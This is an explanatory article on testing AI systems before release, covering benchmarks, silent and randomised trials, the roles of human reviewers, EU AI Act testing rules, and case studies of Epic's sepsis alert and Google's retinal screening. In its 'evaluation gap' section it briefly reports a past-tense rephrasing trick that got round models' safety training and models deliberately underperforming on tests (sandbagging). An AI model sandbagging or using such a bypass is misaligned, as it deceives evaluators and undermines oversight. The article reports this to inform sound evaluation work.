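# Testing whether an AI system works reliably in real use before it is released, and what human review adds

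## What is tested before release, and the four jobs people do in a test

In pre-release testing, the maker of an AI system, or an organisation thinking of buying it, tries to find out whether the system will do its job once people depend on it. The systems tested include hospital alarms for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), software that reads eye photographs and mammograms, medical chatbots, customer-service agents, coding agents, driverless cars and ChatGPT. People nearly always take part, by writing the correct answers, marking the outputs or sitting beside the machine while it runs. A vendor may describe any of this as "human-reviewed".

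Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives an example that illustrates most of the difficulty of testing. A chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer marks the answer correct because the rules are accurate, while another marks it as a failure because a citizen who followed the advice would apply too late. Both reviewers may have read the answer carefully, but they disagree about what the chatbot is for.

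### Consistent and wrong

A system's *intended purpose* is the use, users and setting it is offered for. The benefit chatbot, for example, might be meant to help members of the public claim benefits they are entitled to, using their own phones. A system's *deployment conditions* are the inputs, equipment, users, workload and surrounding procedures it will meet in use. For the chatbot, these might include misspelt questions that mix two languages and a benefits office that changed its forms last month. *Reliability* is how consistently a system does its intended job across repeated attempts and across its deployment conditions.

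Suppose a tester asks the chatbot the same question a thousand times and every time gets the same answer, which leaves out the deadline. The chatbot is consistent but still unreliable, because it fails to do its job each time.

*Validity* is a property of the test, and means the degree to which a result supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. A score of 98% for accurate eligibility rules is good evidence that the chatbot states the rules correctly, but poor evidence that claimants will get their money. *Construct validity* is narrower, and means whether a test measures the ability it is named after. If a tender document presents that 98% as a score for "benefits advice", the test lacks construct validity even though the score was counted correctly, because advice that states the rules accurately is still bad if it omits the closing date.

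A system can also fail when the model inside it is good. The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, and the system is the whole product around it, including its document search, filters, software tools and users. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI) warns in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that a model with a strong leaderboard score may still fail once a developer embeds it in a product. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe how that can happen in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, and the language model presents it as current. A technician accepts it and does the wrong thing to the machine, even though each part seems to have worked when inspected alone.

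For Pan and colleagues, a claim of reliability therefore needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. If the developer changes the prompt, the model, a tool or the document collection, the old results describe the previous configuration, and someone has to retest whatever the change affects.

### Six tests, from the cheapest to the most realistic

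Testers can buy realism, and they pay for it in time, money and risk to other people.

| Test | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The system works through a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. | Can the system do tasks of this kind, and how does it compare with its rivals? |
| External validation | Testers run the system on data from a place or time the developer did not use. | Does the performance survive away from the developer's own data? |
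| Silent trial, or shadow mode | The system runs on live cases, but those who decide cannot see its outputs. | Would the outputs be right on today's cases, as they arrive? |
| Supervised pilot | A few real users act on the outputs while someone watches and can step in. | Does the system work in its users' hands, amid their other duties? |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which people or sites get the system. | Does having the system change the outcome? |
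| Staged release | The developer gives the system to a growing share of users while watching for failures. | What goes wrong at a scale that no trial reached? |

The big step in this sequence is from silent trial to supervised pilot, when people start acting on the system's outputs. Until then, a wrong output harms nobody, but testers can't learn how people respond to the outputs. For example, a silent trial of a hospital alarm can measure how many of its warnings would have been correct, but not whether a nurse with nine other patients would have paid attention to them.

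A *randomised trial* can show whether a system causes a change in outcomes, which the earlier tests cannot. If a hospital switches a system on and deaths fall, the cause may be the system, a mild winter or new staff. A trial assigns patients or wards by chance to have the system or go without, so the two groups should differ only by luck and the system. Statisticians can estimate how large a difference luck would produce.

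These tests are ordered by realism, but developers do not have to run every one in turn. Some go almost straight from benchmarks to staged release. A test's name also does not guarantee its realism. For example, a pilot without the production filters does not test the system that users will get. Singapore AISI advises testers to access the system the way an end user would, with the same tools, filters and stored memory of past sessions, and to isolate the test so that it cannot disrupt live services.

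Benchmarks are still used because they are quick and let buyers compare products, but they also encourage gaming. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, compare this problem to Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which cars ran cleanly in tests but not on the road. Their larger criticism is that a benchmark covers one model, while failures also start in data collection or in the connections between subsystems, and users change their behaviour in response to the system's output.

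### Reading the numbers

Tests of systems that sort cases into positive and negative often report three figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of actual positives that the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of actual negatives that it does not flag. *Positive predictive value* is the share of its alarms that are correct, which determines how often the people who answer them are responding to a false alarm.

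Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is, so it can collapse when a system moves to a new place even though the other two figures stay put. Writing *p* for the share of people who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The same software can produce a larger share of correct alarms in a ward where more patients are ill. For example, suppose a hypothetical alarm has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, it catches 180 of them and raises 80 false alarms, so 69% of its alarms are correct. In a ward where only 20 of 1,000 are ill, it catches 18 and raises 98 false alarms, so about 16% are correct.

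A *confidence interval* is a range around a measured figure that shows how far chance might have moved it. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. If a system gets 90 of 100 test cases right, the interval runs from roughly 83% to 94%. If it gets 900 of 1,000 right, the interval narrows to roughly 88% to 92%. The calculation assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will meet in use. If the test questions are tidier than real ones, for example, even 10,000 of them can give a narrow interval that misses the system's true accuracy in use.

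Testers still have to decide what score is good enough. Singapore AISI suggests two approaches where no standard exists. Testers can list failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, then fix and retest the system until none turns up. The missing deadline looks like a candidate for this list. In other cases, they can compare the system with its previous version, a similar product, or people doing the same work.

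### Four jobs

"Human review" can mean any of four jobs, and they support quite different claims.

*Setting the reference standard* means deciding which answers count as correct. For example, a panel of doctors might label a thousand scans before the software is tested on them. Every later score depends on those labels, and agreement among the labellers does not make them right. Tallam points out that five people who share a misunderstanding will agree with each other. The labels also have to be independent of the system. Tallam describes a controlled study in which crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but they made them more confident and pulled their labels toward the model's guesses, so the model scored higher when the researchers tested it against those labels.

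*Grading outputs* happens after the system has answered. Free text rarely has one correct wording, so graders need a written rubric, and whether the benefit chatbot passes depends on whether that rubric mentions deadlines. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on long-form text generation, in which more than half did not report whether the human reviewers agreed with one another and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements. Singapore AISI still considers human grading the most reliable method, but it is hard to scale, so testers often use a second language model as the grader. That model can give different marks on different runs and may share the biases of the system it grades, so people also check its grading.

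*Checking outputs in use* is the job of the radiologist, clerk or programmer who sees an output and decides whether to act on it. The test should measure this person's performance as well as the software's. The usual weakness is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. A company that promises "a human always checks" is making a claim about how often that human catches errors on a normal day, at a normal workload. It needs to test that claim with the person and the software working together.

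*Supervising a test run* means watching a trial with the power to stop it, as a safety driver does in a driverless car. The supervisor steps in to prevent harm, but the failure that made this necessary won't appear in the outcome figures unless someone records the intervention. A clean trial record shows how the car performed with a supervisor, so it may not show how the car will perform if it is released without one.

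One person may do several of these jobs. A doctor can label the scans, grade the software's reports, and then use the product on her own patients. Claims about each job still have to be kept separate, because excellent reference labels don't show that anyone will catch an error in use, and an alert safety driver doesn't make up for a bad rubric.

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The report synthesizes research on general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task) and was written for governments with guidance from more than 100 experts.

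They trace the gap to three weaknesses. Many benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure the ability they are meant to measure; a multiple-choice format, for instance, may let a model reach the right option by a shortcut. Models may also have seen the questions during training, which is called data contamination. Most developers neither track nor disclose this contamination.

Benchmark scores can also hold steady while a model's behaviour gets worse. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had further trained to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. A buyer who compared only the scores would have had no reason to prefer the safer model.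 A second study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses from models with strong benchmark results.

Nobody can list every failure in advance. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

Systems usually look better in the laboratory than in real use, but tests can also understate what a system can do. In some experiments, models have underperformed on purpose-built tests, a pattern known as sandbagging, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability until after release.

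Bengio and colleagues also report that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025, so the gap is compatible with real improvement. Most of their evidence concerns benchmarks and laboratory tests. It is a strong reason not to release a system based on its leaderboard results, but a much weaker reason not to rely on a good silent trial or randomised trial, which are designed to narrow the gap. The point about unforeseen failures applies to all six tests.

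### European rules for tests on real people

People in a test outside the laboratory can be hurt by a product that nobody has yet approved. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has rules for such tests. The Act defines intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", together with the particular setting and circumstances of that use, as quoted in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Under this definition, a benchmark score is evidence of performance only to the extent that the benchmark resembles that purpose.

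That list defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A supervised pilot clearly fits this definition. A silent trial on live patients seems to fit too, although it is less clear that a patient "participates" in a trial whose outputs nobody sees. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, did not change this definition but widened the range of products that companies may test.

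Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act lets providers run real-world tests on high-risk systems before putting them on the market. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) gives biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment as examples of the areas the original text covered. An amendment added products covered by a list of EU safety laws, including the one on medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the wider rules.

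The main conditions are these:

- The provider writes a testing plan, covering objectives, method, places, population, duration and monitoring, and obtains approval from the national market surveillance authority. In most cases silence for 30 days counts as approval.
- The provider registers the test under a Union-wide identification number.
- The test lasts no longer than it needs to, and at most six months, with one possible extension of six more.
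- Participants give informed consent beforehand. Under the European Union's *Article 61* they must first learn, in clear terms, the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may bring. There is a narrow exception for law enforcement. Participants may withdraw at any time.
- Suitably qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.

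Most of this concerns the job of supervising a test run. The conditions do not cover who sets the reference standard or how graders should settle a disagreement, so a provider has to decide both in the method section of its plan.

Motor vehicles and some other products fall under a separate provision, Article 60a of the European Union's AI Act, which the 2026 amendment added. Member states may allow real-world testing of these products, but a state that does must adopt a framework that requires a testing plan agreed between the provider and the authority. Most of the conditions above carry over, including consent and qualified oversight, but the requirement that outputs be reversible need not. This makes sense for cars, because a turn at a junction cannot be undone. A shop's customer-service chatbot will usually fall outside both articles because the Act does not class it as high-risk, so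 the shop can test it on the public without an approved testing plan.

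## A hospital sepsis alert: external validation and silent trials

Sepsis is a leading cause of death in hospitals, and patients do better when treatment starts early, but it is hard to recognise in time. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher then at the University of Michigan, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be sure about sepsis after the fact but often can't tell whether a patient has it while it is unfolding. Hospitals already store each patient's pulse, temperature and blood results electronically, so software can check them around the clock.

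The Epic Sepsis Model does this. It runs inside the record-keeping software that its maker, Epic Systems, supplies to more than half of American hospitals. Every 15 minutes it gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital picks a threshold, and when a patient's score reaches it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment.

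Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025 Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals on version 2, and more than 100 organisations still on version 1.

### What the AUC measures

Researchers usually summarise a score like this with the *AUC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick at random one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not. The AUC is the probability that the patient with sepsis has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

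AUC = P(score with sepsis > score without) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

A score that ranks patients no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks patients with sepsis above those without it has an AUC of 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve." The curve plots sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases the alert catches, against the share of patients without sepsis it flags, for every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis cases but also flags more patients who don't have sepsis. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it.

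The AUC therefore covers many thresholds that no hospital would use. It also doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, so a hospital can't work out from the AUC alone how many of its alarms will be correct.

### Version 1 and the argument over onset

In 2021 Singh and his colleagues published an external validation of version 1. They used nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 and 2019, and removed scores that had raised the alarm only after a clinician had intervened. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value 12%, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The alert missed two thirds of the cases but still went off for nearly one patient in five, and staff would have had to examine eight flagged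 patients to find one with sepsis.

Singh blamed the gap on the definition of sepsis. He said Epic had trained the model on stays that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician acted on it, such as by ordering antibiotics. But hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss cases. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score, which would then count as a correct prediction even though the doctor had already suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study by Kamran and others, in which version 1's AUC was 0.62 for all predictions but 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for those made before treatment began.

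Yasir Tarabichi, a lung and critical-care doctor at the MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland, describes Epic's definition differently in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021). He writes that a case needed a sepsis diagnosis and either a sepsis-specific order or a completed entry on the patient's chart, and that Epic set the model's target six hours before that. This is stricter than using billing codes alone, and six hours would be a useful warning. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over when sepsis begins. Both AUCs can therefore be correct, but a hospital that wanted to know whether the alert would find patients its doctors were missing needed the Michigan one.

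The two sides' figures were much closer on false alarms. Tarabichi gives Epic's own positive predictive value as 16%, so more than four in five alarms were false even by the developer's figures.

Version 2 dealt with the main complaints. Epic trained it using Sepsis-3, a definition from an international group of experts. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis when a doctor suspects an infection (in practice, orders both antibiotics and a culture, a lab test for bacteria) and the patient's organs begin to fail at around the same time. Epic also let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients.

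### Version 2 in four health systems

Singh and Tarabichi later worked together on the study by Wong and colleagues, the largest published test of version 2. It covered 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. The researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each health system, and compared the systems at those scores.

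| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 beat version 1 everywhere, and its AUCs are in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. But the thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. Michigan would miss more than 40% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would face extra false alarms if it used Michigan's 14. A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee that a larger share of alarms will be correct. MetroHealth has the highest AUC of the four in the table, yet a smaller share of its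 alarms are correct than in Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common.

Wong and colleagues suggest the model is better at spotting infections patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital. In Michigan only 39% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory. The hospitals included from Michigan and Oregon were also all large specialist centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

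The last row of the table matters most to anyone relying on the alert. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count (a routine count of the different blood cells) has come back, because those early scores are too variable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. In Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. The alert would have given no usable warning for these patients, so a hospital manager should probably count them as missed. That lowers the sensitivity in Michigan from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.699). At Emory, where fewer cases were left out, the sensitivity becomes about 54%.

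The system was also live during this test, so clinicians saw its alerts. This makes the results realistic but complicates the reference standard. An alert could lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient who would otherwise have had neither. Those orders are among the criteria for sepsis, so the alert itself would make the case more likely to count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch to version 2, so the effect was probably small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals were already using the alerts to treat patients.

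### How a silent trial works

A silent trial removes that problem. Clinicians never see the scores, so the alerts can't influence the doctors' orders or the labels that depend on them. Researchers later compare the scores with what happened to the patients.

Running a model on live data also reveals faults that don't show up in a tidy research dataset. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is due to a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients. The failure harmed no patients. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which side the blocked kidney was on, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

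### Three AUCs from the same scores

Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals around Boston, ran version 2 in silent mode from August to October 2024. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed the stored scores from 31,951 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of them, or 3.3%. The AUC was 0.86, 0.62 or 0.53, depending on how they counted.

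They got 0.86 by giving each stay a single score, which was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This is close to the usual method in medical journals, and it measures whether the model ever picks out the right patients.

The calculation also makes the model look better than it would in practice. The median stay without sepsis lasted 4.7 hours, long enough for only about 19 scores, which left few chances for a false alarm. The median stay with sepsis lasted 6.8 days, but the calculation excludes any false alarm more than eight hours before onset. Clinicians can't exclude alarms this way because they don't know in advance which eight hours will matter.

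To calculate the 0.62, Tuttle and colleagues started two hours after admission, took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They repeated this every hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. With this method, a high score counts as a mistake even if the patient develops sepsis a day later. The model also gets no credit for catching sepsis that begins before the first check.

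The 0.53 comes from a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues in which each alert silenced further alerts for that patient for eight hours. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for a while so that staff don't get the same warning every 15 minutes. For example, a patient might trigger an alert at 1 p.m., a nurse might find nothing wrong, and sepsis might set in at 9:30 p.m. The 1 p.m. alert would be too early to count as correct, and the system would stay silent until 9 p.m., half an hour before onset. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger early alerts like this, so silencing repeat alerts tends to suppress warnings for the patients who most need them.

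Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, though they say it can't make the alerts more accurate. But the Tufts result suggests that muting can make them less accurate, although 0.53 probably overstates the loss. A nurse who checked the patient at one o'clock may well have kept monitoring them afterwards, and the calculation doesn't count that.

The AUC of 0.62 also looks low compared with those at other hospitals. Wong and colleagues got AUCs from 0.75 to 0.86 when they scored individual predictions of whether sepsis would begin within four hours. Tufts ran Epic's general version without retraining it on local patients, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that retraining would have helped. Their hour-by-hour averaging may also account for some of the difference. A drop this large may be particular to Tufts, but the AUC was also lower for single predictions than for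 whole stays in all four of the other health systems.

Which figure a hospital should use depends on what staff will do with the alert. If they put the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the per-patient figure is a reasonable guide. If a nurse goes to the bedside for each alert, the per-prediction figure is much closer to what the nurse will experience.

### Why most of the alarms are false

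At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the Tufts alert had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. These sound respectable, yet only 14.5% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The arithmetic is short:

- Of the 1,049 stays with sepsis, the alert caught 62%, which is 650.
- Of the 30,902 stays without sepsis, it wrongly flagged 12.4%, which is about 3,832.
- The share of correct alarms is 650 / (650 + 3,832) = 14.5%.

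That makes about six false alarms for every correct one, because there are 29 stays without sepsis for each stay with it. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to about 97.9%, which means wrongly flagging only about 2% of stays without sepsis instead of 12%.

When a condition is rarer, a larger share of alarms are false, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. At Tufts, they varied with age. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, but a smaller share of the older patients' alarms were correct (13.7% against 22.9%). The alert's specificity was 67.8% in the older group and 99.2% in the younger one, probably because many older patients have abnormal readings for other reasons.

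At Tufts, the positive predictive value per prediction was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. Tuttle and colleagues doubt that staff could tolerate so many false alerts. Even the correct alerts often gave little notice, with a median warning of two hours for the 650 cases caught.

### Who decides what counts as sepsis

People set the reference standard in all these studies, mostly without knowing it. A computer, not a panel of doctors, searched the 200,000 records for culture orders, antibiotics and signs of organ failure, so the "right answer" depended on what busy clinicians had ordered at the time. If they overlooked a patient with sepsis and never ordered treatment, the record shows no sepsis, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider review of the records by doctors the better standard.

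Dutta and colleagues measured how much the AUC depends on the definition of sepsis. They ran a locally trained version 2 silently across the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, from March to August 2024, then scored the same outputs against three definitions. Under Sepsis-3, there were 5,832 cases in 198,494 visits, and the AUC was 0.89. The definition used for American hospital quality reports gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94, and the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85.

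A vendor could truthfully quote any of these. The highest AUC also did not come with the most accurate alarms. At the threshold that Dutta and colleagues judged best balanced for Sepsis-3, the positive predictive value was 11.4% under that definition. The quality-reporting definition gave just 6.8% at its own balanced threshold, because fewer than half as many cases meet it. To check that their searches of the records worked, the team reviewed 35 randomly chosen patient records, which is a small sample but more checking than some silent trials do.

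### What silent trials leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and kept 75. The vast majority reported the AUC, predictive values or similar statistics. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against what was clinically true on the ward, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The 75 studies also gave relatively little attention to the people around the system, such as whether the researchers had involved the staff who would use it.

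There are no formal guidelines for running these trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says some of the trials focused on measures that weren't clinically useful. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues argue that hospitals can use a silent trial to choose a threshold, test how the system would fit into daily work and check whether it is fair to the local population. They are drafting guidance on how to do this.

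The main limit of a silent trial is that no clinician sees the alerts, and better guidance won't fix that. The Tufts alert would have caught 650 patients. If it had been live, one patient's doctor might already have suspected sepsis, so the alert would have added nothing. Another patient's nurse might have dismissed it after six false alerts that day. A third patient might have received antibiotics an hour sooner. A silent trial records all three as the same success. It also counts all false alarms the same, whether they would have led to a glance at the chart or to a course of unnecessary antibiotics from a doctor who trusted the alert too readily. Dutta and colleagues say that good statistics in silent mode do not necessarily mean that patients benefit.

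### Showing the alert to half the patients

MetroHealth tested version 1, the model that had done badly in Michigan, in a silent trial and then a randomised one. For the silent trial, Tarabichi and his colleagues ran the score in the emergency department for nine months. With a threshold of 5, it would have raised fewer than 12 alerts a day, with a sensitivity of 89.5% and a positive predictive value of 27%.

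These figures are far better than Michigan's, but the two studies measured different things. The MetroHealth team looked only at emergency patients with a suspected infection, and counted the alert as correct if the patient died or spent three days in intensive care. The more useful finding was that the alert fired before the patient received antibiotics 53.6% of the time, so in about half of cases it could still have sped up treatment.

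*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the randomised study, which ran from August to December 2019. The hospital divided patients by the last digit of their internal ID number. For one group, an alert put a flag on the department's tracking board and notified a pharmacist. For the control group, the computer recorded the alert but showed it to nobody, as in a silent trial.

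| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Deaths in hospital | 4.6% | 8.0% | 0.086 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect. Patients with the alert got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and at home, and both differences meet the usual cut-off of 0.05. The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance, since it is based on 13 deaths against 25. The two groups received antibiotics at similar rates, so the alert doesn't seem to have led to overuse.

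So a score that ranks patients poorly can still speed up their care. Tarabichi argued, in comments published by Case Western Reserve University, that other studies had assessed the score in isolation, which is not how a hospital would use it. This is a fair point, but it also means that MetroHealth's result may not apply to a hospital that switches on the software and changes nothing else. MetroHealth had trained its staff, agreed on a standard response to sepsis and brought in the pharmacists. Part of the time saved came between the doctor's order and the first dose (a median of 0.4 hours against 0.7), a step that pharmacists can speed up but a risk score can't. The study was also small and took place in a single department, whose staff could see which patients had a flag.

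Randomised studies of other sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a Thai hospital trial in which 68.4% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert and 60.1% without it, although the median time fell by only four minutes. In another study, researchers switched on a septic-shock alert in stages, in random order. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, early treatment rates barely differed (39.0% against 38.9%), and the alert made no material difference to shock or the time to antibiotics.

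Studies without randomisation tend to report more impressive results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies and links alerts to a 19% lower risk of death. But an alert can lower the death rate without saving anyone if it leads doctors to diagnose milder cases that they would previously have missed. The patients labelled "sepsis" are then healthier on average, so a smaller share of them die. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about a before-and-after study of Epic's model, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. The MetroHealth study largely avoided this problem because patients in both groups were selected using the same score.

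These findings don't show whether version 2 helps patients. It ranks patients by risk better than version 1 did, but Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure its effect on outcomes, and they call for research on whether it reduces deaths. A hospital already running the model in silent mode is well placed to find out by showing the alerts for half of its patients before showing them for all.

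## Retinal screening in Thailand: clinic conditions and the graders who set the right answer

The sepsis researchers used a computer search of hospital records to set the right answers. With a photograph of an eye, a specialist has to look at it and decide what it shows, and another specialist may disagree.

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if doctors find it too late. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photos to a specialist elsewhere, and the result could take up to ten weeks. Google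 offered software that could, in principle, give a result in ten minutes.

### From photograph to grade

Doctors grade retinopathy on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. A grade of moderate or worse is "referable", meaning the patient should see an eye doctor. Graders also look for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

Google's software is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it on photographs that people have already graded, rather than writing rules for what a leaking vessel looks like. For each photograph, the network calculates its confidence in each possible grade, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise its confidence in the known grade.

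Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, describe how an improved version grades a new photograph. The network gives a confidence between 0 and 1 for each stage of the disease, for macular oedema, and for whether the photograph is clear enough to grade. The software then works down from the worst stage, comparing the confidence for each stage with a threshold that someone has to choose, as with the sepsis alert. If the confidence for proliferative disease is above its threshold, that is the grade. If not, the software checks severe disease, then moderate, then mild, each against its own threshold.

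Google first established the system's accuracy on stored photographs. In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at the company reported a network trained on more than 128,000 images (*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*). *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that, when set to favour catching disease, the network had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4% on 9,963 American photographs, and 96.1% and 93.9% on 1,748 French ones. When it was set to favour avoiding false alarms, specificity rose above 98% in both collections, but sensitivity fell to 90.3% on the American photographs and 87.0% on the French ones.

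These results were excellent, but they came from archived photographs rather than from a working clinic. *Replication study* (2018), an attempt to rebuild Google's system from public images, cites an estimate that only 75% of the photographs in one large public collection were gradable. The others might be out of focus, too dark or too bright. A researcher can leave such photographs out of a test, but a nurse who takes one still has a patient to screen.

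### Turning three opinions into one answer

Researchers can combine specialists' conflicting grades into a reference standard in several ways. The simplest is a majority vote among three or more people who grade separately. Alternatively, two people grade and a more senior colleague settles their disagreements. The slowest method is adjudication, in which the graders discuss each disputed photograph until they all agree.

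The 2016 study used majority votes. To find out what difference this made, Krause and colleagues asked three retina specialists to grade 1,813 photographs separately, then meet to discuss the ones they disagreed on. After discussion, the panel found moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs. A majority vote on the specialists' original grades would have identified 185 of these, or 88.1%. The majority had graded 22 of the 25 missed photographs as "no retinopathy". Individually, the specialists had identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of the 210.

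Much of the disagreement was about very small marks. A speck of dust on the lens can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall that is often the first sign of disease. A microaneurysm can also look like a small haemorrhage, and the difference may decide whether the grade is mild or moderate. The specialists also found the official definitions unclear at the boundaries between grades, so they agreed on more exact definitions. Afterwards, all three said they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in everyday practice.

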